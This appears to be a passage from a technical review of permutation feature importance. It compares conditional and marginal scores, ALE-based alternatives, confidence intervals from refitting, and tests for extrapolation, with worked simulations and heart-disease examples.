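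The paper's evidence can't establish which features deserve the higher scores. Zhou and colleagues apply the method to data on heart disease, liver disease, wine and other subjects, where the true importance is unknown, and judge the corrections by domain knowledge. In the heart data, the scores for age and sex were near zero and rose substantially after correction, which they find reasonable because both matter for heart disease. But a feature can matter for the disease and still add little predictive information beyond a dozen clinical measurements. Where their two versions of the method disagreed, as on the liver enzyme alkaline phosphatase, they again preferred the one that fitted medical expectations.

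### The objection that conditional scores are too low

Zhu and Apley also object that conditional measures underestimate the importance of correlated features, a problem they consider no less serious than extrapolation. Take f(x) = x1 + β2·x2 + 0.5·x3, where X1 and X2 have correlation 0.9, X3 is independent, and all three are standard normal. The conditional importance of X1 is 0.38 and that of X3 is 0.5, although a unit change in X1 moves the prediction twice as far as a unit change in X3. As the correlation approaches 1, the score of X1 goes to zero. If f is additive in a feature, Zhu and Apley want its importance to depend only on that feature's own contribution, fⱼ(Xⱼ).

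Their alternative builds on accumulated local effects, which measure how the prediction responds to small changes in a feature:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals with equal numbers of rows.
2. For each row, move the feature from the lower to the upper end of its interval, leave the other features as they are, and record the change in the prediction.
3. Join these changes across neighbouring intervals into curves that run over the whole range.
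4. Take the variance of the curves as the importance.

Averaging the changes in each interval first gives a single curve, whose variance measures the feature's main effect. Keeping several curves also captures interactions, but it requires a rule for which changes to join. One version uses a tree to link rows with similar values of the other features. No row moves far from its original position, so there is little extrapolation. For an additive function the result is Var(fⱼ(Xⱼ)), half the marginal permutation importance, regardless of the correlation between features.

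*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* also defines an index that averages the squares of local effects without joining the effects into curves. This index shrinks as the intervals get narrower, and it ranked the features wrongly in the ten-feature simulation.

Zhu and Apley generated 200 rows with two nearly equal features and f(x) = x1 + x2², then fitted a neural network, and repeated this 100 times. On average, both their measure and marginal permutation importance gave about the right scores. But relative to its average, the permutation score varied two to four times as much between data sets as theirs did. They left conditional measures out of the comparison because they had rejected them on principle, so the experiment doesn't show how well those measures estimate what they are meant to estimate.

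Small steps solve only part of the problem, because the data may not determine the effect of even a small change in one feature alone. In the model 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, both features score 0.25 on this measure, when the true values are 1 and 0. With least squares and 100 rows, the null feature X2 has an expected score of 0.053, exactly half its marginal permutation importance on the training rows. Zhu and Apley accept this because they set out to interpret the fitted function and treat a poor model as a separate problem, but someone who wants to learn about the data-generating process can't separate the two.

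The reply to their objection is that conditional importance measures a different quantity. If the question is how much X1 adds once X2 is known, a score of 0.38 for X1 is not an underestimate, and this fully answers the claim that the score is wrong.

It works less well as advice. Many analysts who report importance want to know how strongly the target responds to a feature, and a correct answer to a different question doesn't help them. The difference matters in practice, for example, when someone will later control the two features independently, a case Zhu and Apley mention. The correlation in the data then no longer holds, and an analyst would wrongly conclude from a low conditional score that changing X1 has little effect. Predicting the effect of such a change also requires f to describe causal effects, which no importance score can establish. If the features will keep varying together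 and the analyst needs to choose which to measure, the conditional score is the right one.

For linear functions, an analyst can convert the conditional target into the marginal one. Multiplying the conditional score by Var(Xⱼ)/Var(Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ), which is 1/0.19 in the running example, turns 0.38 into 2. The converted score keeps the advantages of conditional shuffling. With an unbiased learner it averages 2 for X1 and 0 for X2, and even for the biased model 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 it gives 1 and 0, compared with 0.55 and 0.45 from marginal shuffling. But the conversion multiplies the score's random error by more than five, and by fifty at a correlation of 0.99. If f is curved or contains interactions, no such factor exists, because f's variation within the narrow range the other features allow doesn't determine its variation over the whole range.

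## How to measure the uncertainty and check for the direction of error

An error bar on an importance score covers only the sources of randomness that the analyst varied. Reshuffling a column, changing the test rows and retraining the model each produce a different kind of variation. None of them measures the gap between the score and the feature's true importance, so the analyst needs other checks to tell whether the score is too high or too low.

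### Repeated shuffling of one model

Most software reports the standard deviation of the score over repeated shuffles, such as the 0.048 for body mass index in the scikit-learn guide. The model and the test rows stay the same, so this number measures only how much the score depends on the order of the shuffled column.

Suppose an analyst fits least squares to 100 rows of the running example and tests the model on another 100. X1's score then has roughly these standard deviations:

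| Source of scatter | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Order of the column, one shuffle | 0.28 |
| Order of the column, average of 30 shuffles | 0.05 |
| Choice of test rows | 0.35 |
| Choice of training rows | 0.85 |

With 30 shuffles, the analyst sees the smallest of these errors and none of the larger ones.

Molnar and colleagues also give a single-model interval that takes the test rows into account. They compute the average rise in loss for each test row, treat these averages as independent observations, and form a t-interval around their mean. The interval applies only to the feature's importance for that model.

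Even for that purpose, the interval is too narrow if the replacement values come from shuffling the test set. Each test row then affects the score through its own loss and through the feature value it supplies to other rows, but the formula accounts only for the first effect. For X1, with 100 test rows and many shuffles, the formula gives a standard error of 0.24, but the actual standard error is 0.35. A nominal 95% interval would contain the model's importance only about 84% of the time.

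### Refitting on resampled data

To include the scatter from training, Molnar and colleagues estimate the learner's expected importance (learner-PFI):

1. Draw a training set from the data, either a subsample of 63.2% of the rows or a bootstrap sample (as many rows as the original, drawn with replacement).
2. Train the model on it and compute permutation importance on the rows left out.
3. Repeat about 15 times and average the scores.
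4. Estimate the variance of that average as (1/m + n₂/n₁)·s², where m is the number of refits, s² is the variance of their scores, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of training and test rows.
5. Form a t-interval with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

Nadeau and Bengio proposed the term n₂/n₁ as a correction for estimates of prediction error. The refits share data, so their scores are more alike than scores from fresh samples would be. With 15 subsamples, the correction raises the bracket from 0.07 to 0.65, which makes the interval about three times as wide.

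Molnar and colleagues tested the intervals on two processes with independent features, uniform between 0 and 1, and noise of variance 1. One was linear, Y = X1 − X2 + ε. The other contained a square root, a square and an interaction. They ran 10,000 repetitions for each combination of process, learner and sample size. The nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the learner's expected importance this often:

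| Learner | Rows | Linear process, uncorrected | Linear process, corrected | Nonlinear process, uncorrected | Nonlinear process, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 | 27% | 70% | 31% | 81% |
| Linear model | 1,000 | 25% | 68% | 25% | 67% |
| Random forest | 100 | 44% | 92% | 47% | 94% |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 42% | 90% | 41% | 89% |
| Single tree | 100 | 52% | 97% | 68% | 99% |
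| Single tree | 1,000 | 42% | 90% | 58% | 97% |

Subsampling mostly did a little worse. When every refit received fresh data, the uncorrected intervals had the right coverage, 94% to 95%, so the shortfall in coverage must come from the refits sharing data.

The correction amounts to assuming that, for any learner, the scores of any two refits have a correlation of n₂/(n₁ + n₂), which is 0.37 with these subsamples. The subsampling results for 1,000 rows are consistent with a correlation of about 0.8 for linear models and 0.5 for forests. That would explain why the corrected intervals are much too narrow for linear models and only slightly too narrow for forests.

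More refits don't help beyond a point. Molnar and colleagues varied the number of refits from 2 to 30 and found that as the number increased, the intervals became narrower but their coverage got worse, because additional refits reuse the same data. They consider 10 to 20 refits a reasonable compromise. Repeated nested cross-validation might estimate the variance properly, but it can take up to 1,000 times as much computation.

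### What the intervals leave out

All these coverage rates are for the learner's expected score, not the true importance. In the running example, if a learner always returns 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, the interval for the null feature X2 narrows around 0.45 as the data grow and excludes the true importance of zero.

Averaging also doesn't remove variance inflation, and resampling increases it because each refit has fewer rows. With least squares on 100 rows, the expected score for X2 is 0.085, but the average over 15 refits on 63 rows each is about 0.135.

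In the experiments in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, averaging the refit importance scores of several neural networks reduced the variance but left a large bias. Stability is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of how stable explanations are as a complement to checks of correctness.

PIMP, a procedure that Ewald and colleagues describe, instead estimates how high a score could be if no feature mattered. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the target, retrains the model and computes the importance scores, then compares the real score with the resulting distribution. In the running example with 100 rows and least squares, X2's score averages 0.17 under a shuffled target, twice its inflation in the real data, because all of Y's variance now acts as noise. PIMP therefore accounts for variance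 inflation, but not for a learner that divides X1's effect between the two features, since shuffling the target leaves no effect to divide.

### Heart disease: one forest and fifteen

Molnar and colleagues applied their intervals to data on 918 heart patients. In cross-validation, a random forest predicted heart disease slightly better than logistic regression and much better than a single decision tree. They trained one forest on 60% of the patients and computed conditional importance on the rest, then repeated the analysis with 15 refits.

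Both analyses ranked the slope of a segment of the electrocardiogram and the type of chest pain among the most important features. The single forest also ranked cholesterol and the resting electrocardiogram near the top, but the refits ranked sex and a change in the electrocardiogram during exercise next. A researcher who saw only the single forest's ranking might have emphasized cholesterol.

In both analyses, only the intervals for the slope and the type of chest pain excluded zero. The single-model interval was therefore enough to cast doubt on cholesterol's importance, even though it leaves out the variation from training. But an interval that includes zero doesn't show that cholesterol is irrelevant to the disease, because the estimates are noisy and the conditional scores measure only what cholesterol adds to the other features. Neither analysis accounts for errors in the conditional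 sampler, which Molnar and colleagues trained only once.

### A test for extrapolation in forests

TRIP, the test by Foote and Krizanc, measures how far an input lies from the training rows in its leaves. A large distance means that the forest is extrapolating. The test works as follows:

1. Add an artificial feature, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and train the forest. This feature is independent of all the others.
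2. Shuffle the feature under study. For each row, compute the average distance to the training rows that share its leaves.
3. Do the same after shuffling the artificial feature.
4. Swap the two distances at random within rows, many times, to see how large a difference could arise by chance.

Foote and Krizanc tested this on four simulated designs with 500 rows. In the first, the target was the sum of eight features plus a little noise, and two of the features had correlation 0.75. Those two had p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the six independent features had median p-values well above 0.5. The test also worked for the sine and cosine of a random angle, which are uncorrelated but completely dependent. In a design with two correlated blocks, it clearly flagged the block with correlation 0.75 but not the block with correlation 0.25, where the lower quartiles of the p-values were above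 0.3.

The test becomes unreliable in high dimensions because all distances become similar. With 50 to 150 rows, the p-values of dependent features rose as the number of features grew from 10 to 250. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining the features into a few sparse components. They reduced 630 genes to seven components in gene activity data from prostate cancer patients. Based on the p-values, three components looked more doubtful than the rest, but the evidence was weak with 34 test patients.

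A rejection shows that shuffling moves rows away from the training data, but the score can still be correct. Suppose a forest in the running example splits only on X1 and predicts perfectly. Shuffling X2 raises the average squared distance in X2 between a row and the others in its leaf from about 0.38 to 2, so the test would reject. The forest ignores X2, and X2's score of 0 is correct.

Foote and Krizanc judge the test by whether it flags features whose marginal score exceeds their conditional score, an excess they call inflation. But the two scores estimate different quantities. In Foote and Krizanc's first design, each correlated feature has a true marginal importance of 2 and a true conditional importance of 0.875, so even a perfect model would show this "inflation". The test applies only to forests and doesn't indicate whether an error is positive or negative. It is most useful for deciding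 which features to examine further.

### Inference in xplainfi

Burk and colleagues include several kinds of interval and test in their software package. They illustrate them on 5,000 rows from Y = 2·X1 + X3 plus a little noise, where X1 and X2 have correlation 0.8. X2 and X4 are null features, and X4 is independent of everything. The methods reach different conclusions about X2:

| Method | Learner | Score of X2 | Result |
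|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal shuffling, corrected interval | Boosted trees | 0.0011 (in R²) | 0.0005 to 0.0017 |
| Conditional shuffling with knockoffs | Random forest | 0.0036 (in squared error) | p = 0.11 |
| Refitting, Wilcoxon test | Random forest | 0.0023 (in squared error) | p = 0.00000002 |

The corrected interval excludes zero, presumably because boosted trees rely slightly on X2. The interval can be correct about the learner and still mislead anyone who reads it as a statement about the data-generating process. The conditional test doesn't reject, which is the desired result for a null feature, but the comparison is imperfect because the learners and losses differ.

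The refitting test also rejects for X4, which is unrelated to every other variable. Burk and colleagues don't comment on this, but a likely cause is the forest's default setting, which considers the square root of the number of features at each split, rounded down. The forest therefore considers two candidates per split when it has four features but only one when it has three, so removing any feature, even a useless one, makes it worse. The test correctly detects that the two forests differ, but the difference doesn't reflect X4's importance. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) likewise distinguishes a feature's importance in the population from its importance to a trained model, and offers refit inference for the latter.

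For marginal importance, Burk and colleagues compare three kinds of interval. The uncorrected intervals are very narrow, and Burk and colleagues warn that they are not valid for inference. The corrected intervals are the widest, and those based on empirical quantiles of the refits' scores fall in between. Burk and colleagues also repeat the recommendation in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024), a benchmark of intervals for prediction error, to use 25 subsamples with 90% of the rows for training, which makes the refits nearly as well trained as the final model. But results for prediction error may not carry over to importance scores, and Burk and colleagues consider the existing coverage studies too few to justify adding more methods.

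When an analyst tests many features, some with no true importance will appear important by chance. The package can adjust the p-values to account for this. Its Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment limits the expected share of false findings but leaves the interval bounds unchanged. Standard intervals for the total Sobol index also fail when the true value is zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose widening them by a term that shrinks as the sample grows, or using a Wilcoxon test, which doesn't depend on large-sample approximations.

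Burk and colleagues also compared their package with others. With the same kind of model, the packages gave almost the same relative scores for marginal shuffling. This confirms that the code works, but the packages would give equally similar scores on a badly biased model.

### Diagnosing the running example

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 training rows and 500 test rows from the running example and doesn't know f. Her first learner uses only the sum of the two features, as an early-stopped network nearly does, and returns about 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. Her second fits both coefficients by least squares. The expected scores are:

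| Score | First learner, X1 | First learner, X2 | Least squares, X1 | Least squares, X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, held-out rows | 0.55 | 0.45 | 2.01 | 0.01 |
| Conditional, held-out rows | 0.19 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Both features shuffled together | 1.90 | (same) | 2.00 | (same) |

She starts with the first learner and wants to know whether X2 deserves its 0.45.

Scores on the training rows differ from the held-out scores by at most about 0.002, so fitted noise doesn't explain the 0.45. This comparison doesn't measure any of the three terms of the gap, but a large difference would still be a warning, because a learner that fits a lot of noise probably also has high variance.

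An analyst can estimate variance inflation without knowing f or observing any targets on shuffled inputs, by training the learner on bootstrap samples and measuring how much predictions vary between the refitted models, first on ordinary inputs and then on shuffled ones. For least squares, this spread is about 0.002 on ordinary inputs and 0.0105 on shuffled ones, and the difference of 0.0085 accounts for X2's entire score. For the first learner, the difference is slightly negative, so its score of 0.45 must have another cause. Subsamples would show only about 58% of the spread, because they share too many rows.

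X2's score falls from 0.45 under marginal shuffling to 0 under conditional shuffling. If X2 is null, the whole 0.45 is error, and it must come from the squared-bias difference because variance has been ruled out. But the conditional score can also be 0 because the model failed to learn a real effect. For X1, a lower conditional score does not by itself prove error, because the target also falls, from 2 to 0.38.

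If f is linear, dividing X1's conditional score by 0.19 should give its marginal score. This holds for least squares, but for the first learner the division gives 1 while the marginal score is 0.55, so that model must be wrong. The comparison can't detect simple flattening, since for the model 0.5·x1 the marginal score and the rescaled conditional score are both 1.

A plot of the predictions before and after shuffling is easier to make. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* includes one for the Boston regression, in which the predictions after shuffling had a long tail of absurd house prices. The first learner would pass this check, because shuffling reduces the variance of its predictions from 0.95 to 0.5. The plot reveals wild extrapolation, whether from bias or variance, but not errors that look plausible.

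On the same 500 test rows, the loss for least squares is about 0.05 lower than for the first learner, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.02. Comparing the losses row by row makes this small difference detectable. With the better model, X1's score is about 1.5 higher and X2's is near zero. This suggests that the first model has a negative cross term for X1 and a positive squared-bias difference for X2. The comparison would not reveal errors that both learners share.

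The example by Burk and colleagues shows the same pattern with real learners. The true importance is 8 for X1 and 0 for X2. The estimates were 6.67 and 0.15 with a random forest, and about 8.2 and 0.005 with boosted trees after conversion from R².

Both learners give the two features nearly the same score as a group, but completely different scores individually. The error is therefore in how the first learner divides the effect between them. If it had shrunk the joint effect, the group's score would also be too low. For example, the model 0.5·x1 gives the group a score of only 1, which indicates a negative cross term.

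**A simulation with known truth.** Molnar and colleagues point out that true importance is available in simulations, where one can study a learner's bias directly. The analyst can build one around her own data:

1. Keep the observed features and choose a function g that might plausibly describe their effect.
2. Generate new targets from g, with noise about as large as the real residuals.
3. Train and score the learner exactly as on the real data.
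4. Repeat this many times and compare the average scores with the true importance under g.

This is the only one of these checks that gives the sign and size of all three terms, because g is known on shuffled inputs as well. The answer holds only for the chosen g, so the analyst should try several. For her first learner, the results would be:

| Function g | True importance of X1 and X2 | Average scores of X1 and X2 |
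|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| x2 | 0 and 2 | 0.45 and 0.55 |

The fitted model is the most convenient choice for g, but here that is the second row, where the learner appears to have no bias. The other two rows show that the scores hardly change when the whole effect moves from one feature to the other, so she can't use this learner to tell which of the two matters.
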